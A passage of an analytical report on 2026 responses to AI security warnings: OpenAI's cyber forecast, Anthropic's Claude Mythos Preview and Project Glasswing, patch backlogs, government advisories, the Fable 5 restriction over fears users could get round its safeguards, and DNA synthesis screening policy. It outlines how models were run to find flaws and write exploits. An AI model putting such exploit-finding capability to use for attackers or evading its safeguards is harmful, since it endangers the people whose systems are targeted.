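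Fewer people may have noticed the help OpenAI offered. Willison (2026), who writes about AI almost daily, said in April that he had missed the February launch of trusted access.

On 11 December, the day after the forecast, the developers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, disclosed three security flaws. Andrew MacPherson, an engineer at the software company Privy, had found previously unknown flaws with help from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The forecast did not prompt this work, since he had already been investigating another React flaw from the week before. Simply asking the model to find the problem did not work. He succeeded only after guiding the model through the usual steps, such as building a test system and bombarding it with malformed data.

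Government agencies responded little in public. CAISI and AISI tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, but both had tested earlier OpenAI models, so this was existing practice. By the end of March, no American or British cyber agency appears to have issued guidance citing the December forecast or the February designation.

Around the end of March, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a joint assessment of what the most advanced AI models could do for defenders. It described ways to use AI to make systems harder to attack and to detect threats better. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presented this as the defensive counterpart to the institute's research, which had found AI agents making rapid progress in realistic attacks. The assessment may have been a response to OpenAI's warning, but AISI's own tests explain it at least as well.

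New Zealand's cyber agency, also called the NCSC, did not publish *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) until 23 April. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, the agency linked this guidance to products like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that a later event prompted it.

### What security leaders were spending money on

Security budgets were growing in early 2026, partly because of AI. BCG, a consultancy, and GLG, an expert network, surveyed 302 security leaders that March. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports that 89 percent had experienced attacks that used AI, and 35 percent had suffered significant operational or financial damage from them. About half expected their organisation's use of AI to push up security spending for another year or two before growth returned to normal.

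None of this is evidence that the leaders were responding to OpenAI. The spending question was about their organisations' own adoption of AI, so a company might have spent the money to stop employees pasting secrets into a chatbot. Leaders who had already suffered AI-assisted attacks had reason to worry about them without a forecast. BCG also attributed part of the increase to growing compliance requirements.

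The breakdown by product does not suggest that companies were responding to the forecast either. A company worried about AI finding unknown flaws might be expected to spend more on vulnerability management, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses in its systems. That category ranked eighth, with 46 percent of respondents planning to spend more on it in 2026, compared with 69 percent for cloud security.

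The survey is more useful as a baseline. If a later survey found a sharp rise in spending on vulnerability management, and respondents attributed it to a particular warning, that would be good evidence that the warning had worked.

### Why was the reaction muted?

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that OpenAI named no product or flaw for defenders to fix, and a busy security team works through a list of specific problems. The React flaw had a name and a catalogue number, and MacPherson was working on it within about a week.

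However, nobody can name a zero-day in advance, and organisations routinely prepare for threats they cannot specify. A hospital can practise restoring records from backups, or install fixes faster, without knowing which flaw attackers will use. The forecast's lack of detail explains why it did not prompt emergency repairs, but organisations could still have announced broader preparations.

Readers may also have discounted the claim because of who was making it. OpenAI was advertising its own security tools in the same post, its main evidence was an exercise score, and one of its staff had said a defended network would easily catch the attacks. A sceptic could later have cited Irregular's results as well.

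The published reactions offer little support for this. Bell and other practitioners found the forecast believable, and a recent report would have given many readers another reason to believe it. SC Media noted that Anthropic had reported in November that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. The sample is biased, though, because journalists tend to quote people who have something to say about a warning, so people who thought it unimportant are probably missing from the coverage.

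The best-supported explanation is that defenders thought existing advice already covered the threat. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, Jon Abbott, head of the security company ThreatAware, said the best defence would still be "nailing the fundamentals first". New Zealand's agency later gave much the same guidance. If the right response to more capable AI is to install fixes promptly and control who can log in, a well-run security team was already doing it.

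The best reply is that the old advice may be correct and still be too slow. OpenAI's High threshold is about removing limits on the scale of attacks. Suppose a team can fix 20 serious flaws a month and normally has to deal with 15. If AI doubles the number that people find, the team faces 30 a month, and after six months it has a backlog of 60:

(30 − 20) × 6 = 60

As attacks speed up, a company with a policy of fixing flaws promptly may no longer be able to carry it out without more staff or better tools. The practitioners quoted in December agreed that attacks would speed up but did not say how much faster defenders would have to work. If a company had quietly hired two more engineers for this reason, it would have been hard to distinguish from one that was following the usual advice.

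## Claude Mythos Preview and the security field's mobilisation, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company withheld it from the public but gave about 50 organisations early access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their products before similar models became common. The British and Singaporean governments published advice on 15 April. By contrast, no British or American cyber agency appears to have issued advice citing OpenAI's December forecast by the end of March.

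### A demonstration instead of a forecast

Anthropic's evidence was zero-days in real products, whereas OpenAI's main evidence in December had been a score on hacking exercises. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The developers had fixed it before the launch, so other specialists could examine it themselves.

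Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* how they put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Copies of the model, told little more than to find a security flaw, then worked through the files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy ran the program to test possible flaws, and a final copy judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the old crash bug.

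The larger advance was in writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview overnight to find ways of running their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. An attacker with no training could presumably have done the same, though this is an anecdote and not an uplift trial.

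Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound formidable, so the independent tests by AISI, the British institute, were important. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI did not find it capable of reliably attacking hardened networks on its own. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that ordinary precautions such as regular patching and strong access controls were still important, and that other developers were probably not far behind.

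The announcement is hard to group with the earlier forecasts and designations because Anthropic was not applying a threshold. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from RSP requirements. It had given its staff an early version on 24 February, seen the jump in hacking ability, and then chosen a restricted release. As far as cyber risk was concerned, its rules would apparently have allowed it to sell the model to anyone.

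Anthropic had also given an accidental warning before the launch. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a draft blog post that leaked through a badly configured publishing system. In it, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. The leak may have alerted some security teams early, but it did not identify flaws for them to fix or give them access to the model.

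### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use it on their own code and on open-source projects. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

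Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. Two security projects received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. Anthropic therefore committed much more to computing than to the wages of the people who would have to fix the flaws found. It was scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, and $4 million shared equally among them would have come to less than $4,000 each. However, partners could also use their credits to write patches, and many later did.

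On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best available tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme's 200 or so members were one in a thousand. That ratio understates the programme's reach, because a hospital that never uses Mythos Preview still benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, provided it installs the fix.

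### Advice from industry and governments

The security industry published a briefing on 13 April about becoming "Mythos-ready", wording that shows it was a response to Claude Mythos Preview. Four official notices followed in less than three weeks.

| Date | Issued by | Names Mythos? | What it adds to older advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | UK technology secretary | Yes | A direct appeal to company boards; the recommended steps are the usual ones |
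| 15 April | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | No | Handle serious flaws as urgent incidents; take poorly controlled test systems off the internet |
| 23 April | New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre | Yes | Ask whether the security team could patch more often; consider advanced AI for code reviews |
| 1 May | UK National Cyber Security Centre | AI in general, as reported | Prepare for a surge of updates across all software |

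The British letter is the clearest case of a warning prompting an official response. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before. She also mentioned that OpenAI had expanded its trusted access programme the night before. She was relying on her own department's measurements as well as a developer's word, which may be one reason she wrote in April when nobody had in December.

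Kendall asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, rehearse their response to an attack and consider insurance. She also recommended Cyber Essentials, a government certificate for basic protections. According to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), ministers wanted businesses to take the same steps against AI cyber threats as against traditional attacks. The new laws and plans she mentioned, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, were already in progress.

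CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) said that advanced models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. The agency had no sign of anyone misusing them. The advisory's date suggests that Mythos Preview prompted it, but it does not name any model or company. Its advice, more practical than Kendall's, was that companies should fix every serious flaw in internet-facing systems, speed up the approval of updates and, where possible, install them automatically.

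New Zealand's NCSC cited Anthropic's report by name and repeated the claim that the model could turn unknown flaws into working exploits. Its advice to technical staff was mostly familiar, but it also gave senior leaders a list of questions to ask, such as how their system for managing flaws would cope with more frequent patching. Answering honestly might lead a company to hire someone, but the agency did not ask leaders to report back.

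Britain's NCSC focused on the volume of patches. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a "patch wave" as AI exposed years of neglected maintenance. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports his warning as being about AI tools used by skilled people, while Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* links it to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which software makers were using while the public had no access.

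Whitehouse's advice went furthest beyond the usual list. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that he wanted organisations to find everything they had exposed to the internet and update that first if they could not update everything. They should also turn on automatic updates, accept some disruption in order to update quickly, and replace equipment too old to receive fixes. Large organisations should check that their suppliers were ready. A company that followed all this would have to spend money and would be preparing for the specific problem that Project Glasswing was creating.

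None of the four notices was binding. They are good evidence that governments had noticed Mythos Preview, and that it prompted two of the notices, but they do not show that any company patched faster.

### More flaws than maintainers could fix

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in the update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

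Anthropic reported that its own scans of open-source software with Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Security specialists, nearly all from six independent firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587, or 90.6 percent, were real flaws, but agreed that only 1,094, or 62.4 percent, were high or critical.

Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to a public dashboard quoted the next day by Openwall (2026), a site for security developers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by an industry association, attributes the delay to a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain much open-source software,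 and for each repair they must understand the flaw, design a fix that breaks nothing else, test it on different systems and agree on a date for announcing it. Several maintainers told Anthropic they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

Maintainers were also already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and the project behind curl, a common tool for transferring data, had closed its public bug bounty because of them. A genuine report from Anthropic could end up in the same crowded inbox.

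Anthropic offered two more reassuring explanations. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had also probably released fixes without announcing them. The second is hard to check, but the first can be tested against the 2 November dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) also counted flaws found by its other models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
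|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, every flaw reported before the May update was more than five months old. Suppose that all 629 known patches had gone to those earliest 1,596 reports and none to the newer ones. Even then, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them:

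629 ÷ 1,596 ≈ 0.39

The 90-day window therefore does not explain most of the gap. In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The share patched doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled. The true backlog is smaller than 4,458, because some maintainers patch without announcing it, some bugs are real but not worth fixing, and about 3,200 of the reports went out without an independent check. None of these corrections seems likely to close a gap this wide.

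In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had been repaired. He also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

Schneier's complaint about secrecy was fair in May, although publishing thousands of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic had tried to address it by posting cryptographic fingerprints of many findings, so that anyone could later check the full reports against them. By November it had published scores of entries naming the project and the flaw, and the maintainers' workload can explain the low repair rate. Schneier's claim about finding flaws is harder to settle. Mozilla found 22 flaws in one version of Firefox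 with Opus 4.6 and 271 in a later version with Mythos Preview, but it may also have searched harder the second time. The evidence that Mythos Preview stood out is stronger for exploits and simulated attacks, which AISI and the Firefox experiment measured.

### What changed in practice

Software makers shipped more patches. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws in Firefox 150. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic collected these examples and had a strong incentive to choose impressive ones, but the larger batches were a real change in the companies' work and took staff time.

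Independent evidence also comes from Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), which counts public records of high and critical flaws from notable organisations. These organisations published about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, submissions of all kinds of flaws to the American national database took from 2020 to 2025 to grow by a similar factor. The two counts cover different things, but ordinary growth can hardly explain a jump of that size within a few months.

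Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had begun a similar effort, called Daybreak, so not all of the increase can be credited to Anthropic. The count also covers all disclosed flaws, whether or not they were fixed. Large companies usually disclose a flaw when they have a fix ready, which suggests that many of the 1,500 came with a patch. Users of the software then had to install each patch.

Companies without access to Mythos Preview could also fix their own code. Anthropic began selling Claude Security, a scanning tool that used its publicly available Opus 4.7, and reported that customers had used the model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than 20 times the number of open-source patches it knew of at the time. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies being able to order their own engineers to fix their code, while open-source projects have to wait for volunteers.

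Changes are much harder to find among organisations that only install software. *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave*, published on the small website Steelwise, describes one possible case. It reports that NHS England told staff to make nearly all its public source code private by 11 May because of what AI could now find in it. If the report is accurate, a large public body changed its practice despite some inconvenience. However, hiding code does not repair it, and anyone who had already copied it could still search the copy for flaws.

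The Cloud Security Alliance told organisations to check immediately whether they depended on any of the 281 open-source projects with newly reported flaws. Few could have checked thoroughly, because Anthropic keeps a project's name secret until the disclosure window closes. Organisations could install published fixes, but for flaws without one they had to rely on general precautions, such as separating parts of their network.

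By the end of July, no evidence seems to have appeared that users in general were installing patches faster. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, but that average presumably leaves out the many flaws they had not yet patched. The median time for organisations to deal with a flaw had risen to 43 days, according to a figure from Verizon's annual data breach report that circulated in June. Since the report covers past incidents, the figure is better treated as a baseline than as a measure of the response to Mythos. No government or large company appears to have published a security budget and attributed an increase in it to the model.

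### The CybaVerse survey

In June, the British security company CybaVerse surveyed 141 professionals at the Infosecurity Europe conference in London. Greenberg's *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* reports that 86 percent thought systems like Mythos would greatly reduce the time attackers need, which would force organisations to patch faster. But 68 percent were not confident that their organisation had the resources or budget to keep up.

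The second figure is the most direct evidence of how prepared security teams felt two months after the launch. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* reported it as more than two-thirds of employers lacking the budget, a stronger claim than CybaVerse's respondents made. A security manager may lack confidence in a budget that turns out to be sufficient, or may be short of staff rather than money.

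The survey has more serious weaknesses. People who attend a security conference are not typical of those who look after computers in schools or small firms, and those who stop to answer a company's questions are not typical of attendees either. Even a random sample of 141 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and this one was not random. CybaVerse also gains if companies worry about patching. Without an answer to the same question from before April, nobody can tell whether Mythos Preview made people less confident or whether security staff always feel short of money.

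Sixty percent of respondents, however, agreed that the excitement about Mythos was making organisations focus too much on the number of flaws and too little on which ones mattered. CybaVerse's chief executive, Oliver Spence, thought it unrealistic to patch everything immediately and advised companies to start with the flaws most dangerous to them.

### Did early access give defenders enough time?

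The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio drew two lessons from these events in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. It credited Anthropic with giving defenders time to test the model, find exposed systems and strengthen them. It also argued that the model's abilities should not have been such a shock, because experts had warned for years that AI was approaching them.

The case for the first lesson is good as far as the partners are concerned. Mozilla, for example, could repair 271 flaws before anyone outside a small group had a model that could find them so easily. Everyone else depended on how quickly those repairs reached them. About two months after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with similar underlying abilities behind new safeguards, to the general public. If a maintainer took the average two weeks to write a patch and a user then took Verizon's median of 43 days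 to install it, the whole process lasted eight weeks:

14 + 43 = 57 days

On these figures, a fix for a flaw reported on 7 April would reach the typical user around 3 June, just in time, but a fix for one reported on 22 May would not arrive until mid-July. This suggests that two months was long enough to patch the flaws the partners found first, but not most of those found later. The calculation is a rough guide because it combines averages from different sources, and Fable's safeguards gave late patchers some further protection.

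SecureBio called the early access an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's decision to behave responsibly. Anthropic's system card supports this, since the company acknowledged there that its policy had not required it to hold the model back. Anthropic has since made the arrangement more formal. In October it opened a verification programme with three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into it. Security teams can apply to the programme, but Anthropic still decides which to admit.

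The second lesson is that organisations had time to prepare before April, but no warning specific enough to persuade a finance director. OpenAI published its forecast 118 days before Anthropic's announcement. A company that had started then could have tested faster patching, listed its exposed systems and replaced some of its oldest equipment by the time Mythos Preview appeared. Much of what Kendall and the NCSC recommended in the spring was work of this kind. Spence's complaint that organisations had "no time to prepare" is therefore hard to accept as it stands.

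That partly excuses the people who did nothing. SecureBio conceded that nobody could easily have predicted when a model would become dangerously capable. The scale was also surprising, and a team that had doubled its capacity in response to the forecast would still have struggled with a month that brought 3.5 times the previous record. Not everyone had ignored the problem. AISI and the British NCSC had published joint advice on AI and cyber defence around the end of March, and techUK, a trade association, said its industry had expected both the benefits and the risks for years.

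Governments reacted more strongly to Mythos Preview than to the forecast. This may be because Anthropic had found real flaws, a government institute had confirmed the model's abilities, and some of the world's largest software companies had joined a programme to deal with them. These happened together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Earlier warnings may also have made officials more willing to believe this one.

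### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

American officials had more notice than most, because Anthropic was already discussing Claude Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with them when it launched Project Glasswing in April. Yet when Fable came out in June, some officials feared that users could get round its safeguards and reach the underlying hacking ability. According to SecureBio, they raised this through informal contacts rather than an established procedure. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

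The officials' worry was reasonable, since Anthropic had written on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for such abilities to be released generally. But the restriction fitted the danger poorly. It would have let an American criminal use the model while denying it to a British hospital's security team, and because Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone, American defenders lost it too. The department administers export controls, which deal with foreigners, so it may simply have used the power it had.

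The 90-minute deadline suggests that the government was willing to act on a dangerous capability, which nobody could have said after the December forecast. It is also strong evidence that officials had not decided in advance what would justify a restriction, or how to impose one without shutting out defenders. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is part of the same department, so the department had people who could have examined the safeguards.

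SecureBio's account needs some caution because the organisation designs tests of dangerous AI abilities and was using the episode to argue for a permanent system of independent testing, above all in biology. It also describes the 90-minute deadline as reported, and the department may have had information it did not share. But officials had time during two months of discussions to agree on a procedure with Anthropic, and nothing in SecureBio's account suggests they had one.

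## Biosecurity preparations from April to December 2026

Biosecurity preparation became more concrete in 2026. OpenAI gave named laboratories an AI model for defensive work, AI company heads and DNA suppliers jointly asked Congress for mandatory screening, and the White House issued its overdue screening policy. OpenAI's programme has the clearest link to the 2025 warnings. Most of the government's work stems from a commission's April 2025 report or the May 2025 executive order. No official document from these months appears to cite Claude Mythos Preview as a reason for biological precautions.

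### GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense

On 17 April OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for research in biology and drug discovery. On 29 May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, a trusted access programme for people who protect others from disease.

OpenAI opened the model to two groups. Developers of defensive tools at universities, non-profits, companies and government-linked bodies can apply from any country. OpenAI sponsors their access and helps them launch their products. Selected American and allied government teams can also request access if they have an approved mission in public health or biodefence. The work may include modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks, screening DNA orders, planning a response and developing vaccines or drugs.

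| Partner | Intended use of GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening systems for DNA orders | Analyse sequences and write detailed threat assessments |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory | Interpret complex data and choose better candidates for medical countermeasures |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Speed up the screening of mutant enzymes for treatments and for studying new threats |
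| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which supports vaccine development | Develop vaccines faster, including against the Ebola outbreak then under way |

According to OpenAI's own announcement, Fourth Eon was "excited to test" the model, Livermore was examining how such tools could help, and the Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build it into an existing system. None of them reported a result, and there seems to be no independent evidence that the model has improved anyone's defences. By contrast, within seven weeks of Project Glasswing's launch, outsiders could count the patches that Mozilla had shipped.

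In the announcement, OpenAI cited its July 2025 designation of ChatGPT agent as High. It was already preparing a trusted access programme for biodefence researchers then, but did not open it for more than ten months. OpenAI is unlikely to have built GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model, in response to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only ten days before GPT-Rosalind came out.

Rosalind Biodefense is therefore a real response to a warning, but OpenAI supplied both the warning and the response. It had done the same in 2025 with its summit and its investment in Valthos. This is partly unavoidable, since only OpenAI can give anyone access to its models. The programme may also win OpenAI government customers, and the partners' willingness to try a sponsored tool doesn't show that they considered the danger urgent. It would be better evidence of a change among defenders if Livermore moved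 staff to the project, or if Fourth Eon's customers began refusing orders they would once have filled.

### The biodefence action plan

On 4 June OpenAI published a broader plan, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It has five parts:

- trusted access for defenders;
- faster development of medical countermeasures;
- earlier warning of outbreaks;
- better diagnostics, preparedness and response;
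- measurement of both the risks and the benefits of AI in biology.

OpenAI gave more detail about access than it had in 2025. Government partners would work on defined projects with authorised users, and experts would review the model's scientific output. OpenAI could narrow or withdraw access. It ruled out using the model to plan or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research.

OpenAI's requests to governments were also more specific than the four suggestions in its June 2025 forecast. It asked governments to name priority threats, pay for places to test AI tools, and try the tools in preparedness exercises with clear measures of whether readiness improved. A health department could run such an exercise without a new law. But OpenAI attached no sums, deadlines or targets to its own commitments, so it will be hard to tell whether it has kept them. It promised to share "high-level findings"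 where publishing them would not help an attacker.

### The open letter to Congress

On 3 June, the day before the action plan, almost 70 people published an open letter asking Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. The heads of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. So did James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which suppliers formed in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards.

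The signatories wanted suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences, confirm that customers were legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check. They asked Congress to act in its current session and suggested that states consider their own rules.

The suppliers' signatures are more informative than the AI companies' because suppliers would have to do the screening. Suppliers also had a commercial reason to sign, since many large ones already screen voluntarily and a law would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. Their support is therefore less of a sacrifice, though it also suggests that they consider compulsory screening practical.

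The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). The text does not use their own warnings as an argument, and it mentions neither the 2025 designations nor Mythos Preview. It notes that AI now outperforms virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence about the present danger "genuinely mixed" and says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This wording probably helped attract a broad group of signatories, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

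The letter had at least one visible effect. Three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff cited it when he asked the White House what had become of its screening framework, and warned that malicious actors could use advances in AI to develop pathogens. He was responding to a request for a law that AI developers had signed, rather than to an announcement about a model. His inquiry took little effort, and the White House did not issue the policy until more than four months later.

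### The Cotton-Klobuchar bill

Congress already had a biotechnology security bill, S. 3741, to consider. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2026, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). He and his Democratic co-sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, announced it the following week.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Suppliers would have four main duties:

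- check orders against an official list of dangerous sequences;
- verify who their customers are and whether they have a legitimate purpose;
- share information about suspicious orders, in a form that protects privacy, so that a central system can spot a buyer who splits an order among several suppliers;
- accept audits, including test orders at random intervals from people playing the attacker.

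The bill would cover anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, and anyone who makes, sells or resells synthesis machines to them. It would apply whether or not the customer has federal funding, so a beginner working alone would face the same checks as a university laboratory. It would also apply to foreign suppliers with US customers, though American officials might find it hard to audit them.

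The sponsors also tried to limit the burden on ordinary research. Suppliers could offer faster review to established institutions and skip customer checks for plainly harmless products. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years and could provisionally add newly discovered dangerous sequences to the list.

A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000. Losing business might matter more to a large supplier. A supplier that failed its audits and did not correct the problem could lose its approved status, and federally funded laboratories could then no longer buy from it. The bill as introduced contains no general requirement to keep records of orders, although the signatories of the June letter considered such records essential for tracing an attack.

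The bill predates Mythos Preview by 68 days, so the cyber events of April cannot have prompted it. Whether the biological warnings influenced it is harder to judge. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) says that recommendations by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology partly inspired the bill. The commission's report dates from April 2025, before Anthropic activated ASL-3 or OpenAI published its forecast (*House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*, National Law Review, 2026).

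Supporters of the bill have connected it to AI. Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* presents it as a response to fears that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain. But the bill contains no mention of AI. Its closest reference is to the growing ability "to design novel nucleic acid sequences", which fits specialised design tools better than chatbots that advise beginners.

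The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as introduced on 31 August and before the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It is apparently the bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk described in September as narrower than the Senate's.

On 12 November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in 2027. Neither chamber appears to have passed either bill by December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. If the next Congress passed a similar bill in March 2027, Commerce could take until March 2028 to write the rules, more than two and a half years after OpenAI's forecast.

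### Screening rules at the end of 2026

| Jurisdiction | Rule or proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | White House policy of 5 November 2026 | Binding, with full effect in October 2027 |
| United States, all other buyers | Senate and House bills | No national requirement to screen |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
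| European Union | Proposed biotechnology law of December 2025 | Apparently not yet in force |

The November policy is the largest concrete change in the United States, because suppliers must now prove that they screen if they want federally funded customers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage of the policy.

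Other specialists quoted there pointed out gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that suppliers have to screen only sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, so someone could buy shorter pieces from several companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many synthesis machines already in laboratories, since the policy covers only new ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace old machines but don't have to. She added that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any.

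Funding is another weakness. NIST, the federal standards agency, must write the standards, test the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. Endy thought this was a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. A later administration could also change the policy without Congress's approval, which is one reason NTI wants a law.

Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work, has set targets for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80 percent of suppliers screen and that nine in ten of those would catch a dangerous order:

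0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 28 percent chance of getting past screening, but one who knew which companies did not screen could go directly to one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax. A law requiring every supplier to screen would deal with the problem more directly, at least within the country that passed it.

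The difficulty is larger abroad. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and recommends that Washington and Beijing discuss screening in their talks on AI. The cost would fall mostly on suppliers, so neither government would have to slow its AI companies. Without such an agreement, a buyer turned away by American companies could try a supplier elsewhere.

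### Why Washington took more interest

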